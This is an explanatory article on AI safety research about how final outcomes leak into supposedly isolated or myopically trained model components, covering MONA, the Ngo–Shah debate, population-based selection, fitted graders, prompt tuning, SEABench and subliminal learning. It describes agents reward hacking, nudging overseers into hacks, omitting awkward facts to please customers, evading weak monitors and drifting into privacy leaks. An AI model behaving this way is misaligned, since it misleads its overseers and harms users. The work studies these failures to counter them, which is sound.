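| 1. Forecasts whether it would help if the overseer finished the task | Restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
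| 2. Forecasts its usefulness if the agent continues, without watching what the agent does next | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| 3. Uses a forecast from a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| 4. Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward obtained | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
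| 5. Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the result | Incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| 6. Lets the agent finish the task in reality and assigns credit as ordinary training would | The method is ordinary training |

The frozen decision-maker is an example of the fourth method, with a model in place of the overseer. The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. It requires less of the overseer than the first method, because people can often judge a plan they could not have devised or carried out.

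A developer could move a frozen partner up the scale by scoring the component on the partner's rating of its output instead of the partner's results. In one suggested variant, a stronger model advises a weaker, trusted model that makes the decisions. Training rewards the stronger model when the weaker one rates the advice highly, however well the weaker one then performs. A trick that improves results without the weaker model understanding it therefore earns no reward, but the stronger model can still earn reward by making bad advice sound convincing.

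The second method would not automatically protect the customer-service system either. An overseer who predicts customer satisfaction from the summaries alone might prefer a summary that leaves out the awkward fact. The overseer would need to compare each summary with the original letter and reject any that omit the fact. MONA provides no other protection here, because misleading the overseer in a single summary is a single-step hack.

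Experiments so far have been small. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. In the camera task, Heath replaced the exact approval with simple classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and hacking. The best run with calibrated classifiers never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to hack it, so this result does not show that learned approval is safe. Heath left the fourth and fifth methods for future work.

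### What MONA gives up

MONA agents will almost always get less measured reward than agents from ordinary training, because ordinary training optimises that reward directly. The more serious drawback is that MONA does not reinforce a good strategy if the overseer cannot see its point. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer asked to approve it in advance would probably have refused. *MONA* acknowledges that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with this method.

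The developer also has to choose how much the agent may do in one step. MONA offers no protection within a step, so each step should be small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Very capable agents might require extremely short steps, and nobody knows how short.

For these reasons, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve their monitoring instead and correct reward hacking when they found it. They expected this approach to become inadequate once important hacks went unnoticed or developers could no longer correct them in time. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the developer does not trust the monitor to catch them. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

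### Does replacing outcomes with approval make training safer?

*MONA* cites Richard Ngo as a critic of myopic training. Ngo argued in 2020 that training on an overseer's approval sacrifices a lot of capability for no clear safety benefit.

His argument about capability is that myopic training is harder for the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email and nobody can yet tell whether it was a good idea. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait to reward the agent until a helpful reply arrives, and the training procedure passes the credit back to the email. With myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email immediately. For a game such as Go, the overseer would have to understand the value of every move, instead of only recognising who won.

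Ngo also argued that any approval score can be turned into a reward for ordinary, far-sighted training. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. The equivalent reward is:

R = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in s′)

Here γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step. A far-sighted agent trained on R has the same best policy as a myopic agent trained on M. Ngo concluded that if long-term planning helps one agent earn its reward, it helps the other just as much.

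The awkward fact shows how the conversion works. Take γ = 1 and suppose that omitting the fact gets less approval now but makes much higher approval possible at the next step:

| Summary | Approval now | Best approval at next step | Converted reward R | R plus best approval at next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the fact | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Without the fact | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

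The far-sighted agent also prefers to include the fact, because R subtracts whatever the agent would gain later by omitting it. The equivalence is therefore correct, but it does not make ordinary rewards for outcomes equally safe, because they don't include this subtraction. Rohin Shah, later senior author on *MONA*, replied that the conversion has no practical benefit. The approval is already a measure of how good each action is, and the conversion makes the agent work this out again.

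Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that thinks only about the present, and that judging actions in advance is a handicap. He mainly argued that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in a reward. A slightly wrong reward for collecting berries could favour an agent that seizes power to collect more of them, but an overseer who sees the agent start to seize power will disapprove. Ngo answered that an overseer who notices the agent seizing power could also penalise it in ordinary training.

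They also disagreed about manipulation. Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole run before approving individual actions, which would reduce the handicap. Ngo objected that if the run ended by fooling the overseer, the overseer would approve every action that led there, just as ordinary training would reinforce them. The experiment with the frozen decision-maker supports Ngo, because the unwanted influence returned when approval depended on an outcome.

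Ngo went further and argued that forecasts have the same problem. In his example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in later chapters. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A prediction detailed enough to include the propaganda may persuade the overseer, but Ngo expected a vaguer one to be too vague to train a competitive agent on difficult work. To train an agent to build a rocket, for example, the overseer would have to know months in advance which nuts and bolts will be useful.

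The main experiments in *MONA* are evidence against the broad claim that myopic training brings no safety benefit. With the same rewards, the myopic agents avoided hacks that ordinary training reinforced. But these tasks did not require the overseer to foresee anything as complicated as a novel or a rocket, so they barely test Ngo's argument about difficult work.

Shah replied to that argument that the overseer does not have to be an unaided person. An overseer who can consult many AI assistants, or hear two AI systems argue opposite sides, might understand more than the agent it is training. It could then judge an action in ways other than predicting its consequences. Shah conceded that if the agent is more capable than its overseer, myopic training will probably do little better than ordinary training, if at all.

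## How can downstream results still shape an isolated component?

Isolation controls which training signals adjust a component's parameters. But developers also choose which version to keep, what data to train the component on, how to grade it and what instructions to give it. If they base any of these choices on the system's final result, that result can shape the component even though no gradient or reward crosses the interface. This leakage does not depend on shared parameters, so using separate models does not prevent it.

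### Choosing the version with the best final result

Suppose a developer trains N summarisers separately, each only on accuracy, and then keeps the one that gives the whole customer-service system its highest score. Say random differences in training give each summariser a 10% chance of picking up a habit of leaving out awkward facts. In the running example, this habit lowers accuracy from 1.0 to 0.8 but raises the total score from 1.4 to 1.7. The developer will therefore keep a summariser with the habit whenever at least one has it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^N.

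| Number of versions N | Chance that the chosen version omits the fact, if chosen by final score | The same chance, if chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 88% | Practically zero |

No summariser ever got credit for customer satisfaction, but with 20 versions the deployed one very probably serves it.

A developer who chooses only once can pick only from the variation that already exists. Suppose separately trained copies of component A give outputs scattered around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and k is again 2. Out of ten copies, the one with the lowest total loss will have an output of about 1.15 on average, well short of the 1.8 that joint training reaches. But if the developer copies the winner, varies the copies by the same amount and chooses again, the output rises by about 0.15 per round and gets close to 1.8 after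 five rounds. If the developer instead retrains every copy on its local loss before each choice, the outputs return to around 1 and the gains do not accumulate.

### Selection can make myopic learners far-sighted

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how automated selection affects learners whose own training is myopic. *Auto-induced distributional shift* occurs when a learner's behaviour changes its own future inputs. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it, given enough capacity and training.

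The selection method was *population-based training*, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the software replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. It copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, so it selects directly for behaviour.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner's second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the present squared error and reduces the next step's error by the variance of the first number. A far-sighted learner would do this if that variance were large enough.

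The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Each time an agent cooperates, it gets 0.5 less reward now and 1 more at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents with a policy-gradient method that gave no weight to later rewards, so a properly myopic agent should defect.

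The learners passed both tests almost every time without selection but often failed with population-based training, although the loss and reward were the same. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner by chance. They were also more common when selection was more frequent. This fits the example of component A, where local training undoes the effect of selection only if it has enough time between rounds.

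Selection favoured cooperation even when it compared only the rewards from a single step. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated at the last step too, so its present reward tends to be higher. An agent that switches to defection gains 0.5 once, but then gets −0.5 at every step, while steady cooperators get 0.

They also replaced population-based training with a second policy-gradient procedure, which adjusted the learners to maximise their reward summed over one or more steps. This also made agents cooperate, but only when the sum covered more than one step. Selection can therefore undo myopia either by optimising over a longer period or by responding to this correlation.

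Krueger and colleagues then used the simulation of article recommendations that Farquhar and colleagues later adopted. Selecting recommenders for accuracy every ten steps made them accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the simulated audience usually contained only one type of user. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive.

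These experiments showed the selection route directly, but in very small systems designed to allow it. Ordinary engineering creates similar conditions. *Optimas*, for example, accepts a new configuration of a component only if it improves the whole system's result on a small validation set. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmark scores as evolutionary pressure when developers use them to choose which models to build on. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the extreme case, in which only agents that take the rewarded action leave copies. Both papers are theoretical or simulated, so whether selection has made a deployed component steer its neighbours is still a matter of argument.

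### Countering selection

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which places each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy. Since the two compete under selection, cooperating no longer gives a learner an advantage.

In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

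Context swapping did not work in the recommendation simulation. Krueger and colleagues found that without selection it slowed learning, and with selection it made no significant difference to the shift. In their own runs, Farquhar and colleagues found that swapping reduced the drift in users' preferences at first but eventually increased it, because the recommenders became more accurate. They point out that the copies of the environment diverge over time and each recommender returns to the same copy at regular intervals. Each recommender can therefore still benefit from its earlier influence on that copy.

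Swapping would not help the developer with 20 summarisers either. It separates a learner from the later effects of its behaviour, but the benefit of leaving out an awkward fact comes on the same letter.

The direct remedy is to choose between versions by the local objective, as in the right-hand column of the table. A developer who does this may have to reject the version that makes the whole system work best. The rule is also hard to follow strictly, because no company will deploy a component that makes its product fail. As a compromise, the developer can use the final result only as a minimum standard. If any summariser with a total score above 1.3 is acceptable, versions with and without the habit all pass, and the developer can then choose the most accurate. The final result can still rule out a version, but exceeding the standard doesn't make a version more likely to be chosen.

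### Training data that depend on downstream results

A component can also learn from the final result through its training data. Suppose a developer trains the summariser only to imitate recorded summaries, which is a local objective. After each round of use, the developer keeps the summaries from cases where the customer was satisfied and trains the next version on those. Take 0.9 as the chance of satisfaction when the summary omits the awkward fact and 0.4 when it includes the fact. Each round of filtering multiplies the odds of omission by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25:

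| Rounds of filtering and retraining | Share of summaries that omit the fact |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 74% |

A filter that selects the summariser's training examples by customer satisfaction acts as a reward, even though satisfaction never appears in the summariser's loss.

Downstream components can affect the data even if the developer keeps every case. If bad replies drive away customers with complicated complaints, the remaining letters will be easier to summarise. A summariser retrained on those letters may get worse at complicated ones while its measured accuracy rises.

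Krueger and colleagues cite a medical example of data that reflected earlier decisions. A model predicted that asthmatic patients had a lower risk from pneumonia. It did not account for the more aggressive treatment these patients had been receiving, which had lowered their risk. If doctors had relied on the prediction and treated them less aggressively, they could have harmed them. The doctors' decisions are downstream of the risk model but also shape the records it learns from, and this can happen even if no component is designed to produce it.

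Observations therefore show that downstream behaviour changes the data, but the claim that a supposedly isolated language-model component learns to serve its neighbours in this way rests on arithmetic like that in the table above.

A developer can weaken this route by keeping cases regardless of how they ended. To deal with changes in who writes and how, the developer could have an older, fixed system serve a random group of customers and collect training letters only from them. Those customers would get worse service, and the developer would have fewer letters to train on. Freezing the summariser permanently avoids the problem, but its summaries may become outdated, as component A's estimate did in the earlier example.

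### Graders fitted to final outcomes

The globally aligned local rewards of *Optimas* come from graders that the software fits to the results of the whole system. To build a grader for one component, it takes these steps:

1. It runs the system up to that component and draws two candidate outputs.
2. It runs the downstream components on each candidate, several times if their behaviour is random, and averages the final scores.
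3. It labels the candidate with the higher average as the better one.
4. It trains the grader r to give that candidate the higher score.

The loss for the last step is

loss = −log σ(r(x, better output) − r(x, worse output))

where x is the component's input and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the grader separates the two scores. When any component changes, the software gathers new comparisons and adjusts the graders to match.

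In the awkward-fact example, the software would label the omission as better in step 3, which is how the grader comes to favour it.

*Optimas* includes a theorem that, under certain conditions, maximising the local reward over one component's configuration gives the same solution as maximising the final reward. Under those conditions, downstream results shape the component as fully as if it had been optimised for the final reward directly.

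The average improvement over competing methods was 11.92%, which shows that fitted graders carry information about final results to the components. Several of the competing methods also tuned components on the system's results, so the figure doesn't measure how much a developer would lose by using an independent grader. The experiments also didn't test whether any component had learned to leave out or distort information. The closest observation comes from the loan experiment with a frozen decision-maker, whose decisions served directly as the grade.

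To prevent this, the developer has to base the grading standard on the task itself. For the summariser, people could compare letters with their summaries without seeing replies or satisfaction scores, and the developer could fit the grader to their judgements. These judgements are expensive to collect, and they capture what the drafting model needs only if somebody can describe it to the raters. The developer can also test an existing grader on pairs of summaries that differ only in the awkward fact.

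### Prompts and memories around a frozen model

A frozen language model's output still depends on its instructions. The summariser's output is A(x, s; θ), where x is the letter, s is the instruction and θ is the set of frozen parameters. If a developer tunes s based on the final result, s plays the same role as a trainable parameter.

For example, the instruction "summarise the whole letter" might lead the frozen summariser to include the awkward fact, while "summarise the letter so that we can reply warmly" might lead it to omit that fact. The second instruction would give the system a higher total score, so a search over instructions would keep it even if nobody intended the omission.

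Several published tools, including DSPy and TextGrad, automate this kind of search by tuning prompts in systems with many components. With TextGrad, a language model criticizes a result, and the software uses that criticism to revise the text that led to the result. This is credit assignment in words, so a stop-gradient has no effect on it. According to *Optimas*, DSPy improved a system that answers questions in several steps but sometimes made other systems worse, including a product recommender.

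Agents can also rewrite their own instructions and memories. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants whose parameters stayed fixed. Each assistant first worked on tasks with up to three attempts and received feedback on how well it had completed them. Between attempts it could update either its operating instructions, its memory procedures or its reusable tools. The researchers then switched off the updates and gave the assistant new tasks, where a habit that had helped earlier might do harm. For example, an assistant that had learned to give fuller answers could disclose private details to someone who did not need them.

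The benchmark has 48 such sequences. In all but one comparison across three language models, assistants with updates completed more of the later tasks than assistants without them. In every comparison, the assistants with updates also had safety failures that the researchers traced to earlier updates, while those without updates remained safe.

Das and colleagues revised the tasks to bring out these failures and chose safety tests that an assistant without updates could pass. Their results therefore show that such failures exist but don't measure how often they would occur in normal use. Each assistant also learned from its own earlier tasks, not from a component that used its output. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar drift in agents that repeatedly met easy problems where saving effort was beneficial. Models trained on human preferences did better than the base model at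 first, but after enough of these problems they did worse on difficult ones.

These studies are good evidence that text tuned based on results can change what a frozen model does. It is less certain whether such tuning makes one component serve another in a pipeline, though the mechanism is the same.

The simplest countermeasure is to freeze the instructions and memory along with the parameters, or to tune them only on the local objective, but the system then loses the gains in task completion. People can read every change to text, which is an advantage over parameters. However, a reviewer may still approve a harmless-looking rule such as "be thorough" without foreseeing where the component will apply it. Das and colleagues also found that monitoring the assistants' written reasoning could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

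### Motives that a component already has

All of these routes carry information from downstream, but a component may also pursue distant results for reasons unrelated to that information. Most language-model components begin as general models trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it written by people who have long-term plans and want to influence one another. A model might acquire similar motives from this text before anyone gives it a local objective.

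Isolated training removes such a motive only if it lowers the local score. For example, an accuracy grader penalizes a summary that omits the awkward fact. But if a summary scores 1.0 whether the fact comes first or last, the model's earlier tendencies can determine where it puts the fact. Isolated training can also leave in place motives that don't affect the model's behaviour during training but would in situations that training did not cover.

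Some evidence suggests that ordinary prose can give a model preferences. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained a small language model on artificial documents that presented a certain animal as the one people love most. The model became more likely to name that animal when asked for a preference. Naming a favourite animal is very far from planning to influence a downstream component, though, so the idea that pretraining produces far-sighted motives that survive isolated training has been argued for but not demonstrated.

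A developer could avoid inherited motives by training the component from scratch on data for its own task. The component would then lack most of the general knowledge that makes language models useful, so this approach is realistic only for narrow tasks.

### Cooperation between similar components

Components that reason alike might cooperate even if training never rewards them for it. In the button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, an agent passes up a point because it believes its predecessor made the same choice. Agents that are unsure which agent they are can cooperate this way without trading with each other.

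Suppose pressing the button still earns 1 point, but now takes 10 points from every agent that acts after step 1,000. An agent that does not know the current step must consider that it may be one of those agents. If the probability of this is q, pressing earns it 1 − 10q points on average, so it should refrain if q is above 10%, even though it values only its own immediate reward.

The customer-service system gives components less reason to cooperate. A summariser that values only the accuracy of its summary has nothing to gain from a deal with the drafting model, because the drafting model's reply cannot change that accuracy. But the same model might fill both roles and choose a policy without knowing which role it has. If it omits the fact, it loses 0.2 points as the summariser and gains 0.5 as the drafting model, so omission raises its expected score if it believes it has at least a 29%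 chance of being the drafting model. In practice, a component reading a customer's letter can easily tell that it is the summariser, so a developer can remove this uncertainty by making the roles clear.

Nobody has shown that deployed language-model components cooperate for such reasons. The closest result comes from another of Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, this time without selection. Each agent used *Q-learning*, which estimates a value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It gave no weight to later rewards and acted at random a tenth of the time, yet 10 of the 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time.

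The explanation is again a correlation. The agent kept one estimate for cooperating and another for defecting, each averaged over whatever it had done at the previous step. Because the agent tended to repeat itself, it often cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. This made defection look worse than it was. In the cooperative agents, both estimates stayed at around −0.07.

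The researchers set the first state to "cooperated" and gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without these starting conditions, the agent always learned to defect. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can cooperate with its past self through correlation alone, without reasoning about copies or receiving credit for future results. Context swapping completely prevented this cooperation.

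One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects policy-gradient training to discourage cooperation between similar agents, as long as the training includes situations like those the agents will meet later. They think selecting whole policies, as population-based training does, could bring the cooperation back.

The post suggests designing agents that always defect against copies of themselves. It acknowledges that agents using ordinary causal reasoning might change themselves to cooperate, since agents that cooperate do better in many situations. Another commenter thought that making sure an agent had this property would be about as hard as aligning it. Building the components on different base models is more practical, but the developer then has to maintain several models and may have to use a weaker one for some of the work. Different models can also still reason alike.

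### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Research on *subliminal learning* gives another reason to be careful with components that share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which other researchers introduced in 2025. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of numbers. Software discards any response that contains anything other than numbers. A "student" copy of the same base model then trains on the remaining responses. In some cases, the student afterwards names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before.

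If a developer trains an upstream component on text from a downstream one, the upstream component may pick up the downstream component's traits even if the developer checks the text for unwanted content. The two models are not cooperating when this happens, since neither gains anything by it.

The effect is usually much weaker between different models:

- Tang and colleagues measured how far students' preferences rose above those of comparison students that had trained on neutral numbers. Among students that exceeded every comparison student, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and 2.5 points when they came from different model families.
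- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers after training on a Qwen teacher's numbers. A Llama student that trained on the same numbers did so in only a few percent.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

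The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with adapters and found that the transfer depended on the adapter's size and the surrounding text. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues found no transfer when training adjusted the whole model, but Tang and colleagues did, in a model with 160 million parameters, so the question is not settled.

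It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with a teacher that loves owls cannot distinguish a preference for owls from a general tendency to mention them. Likewise, a component that often mentions satisfied customers has not necessarily learned to pursue their satisfaction.

A developer can reduce the risk by training the upstream component on text from people or from a different model family. Text from people is expensive, and text from another model family may suit the component less well. Freezing the upstream component before any downstream output exists prevents the transfer entirely, but then the developer cannot use anything the system produces to improve the component.
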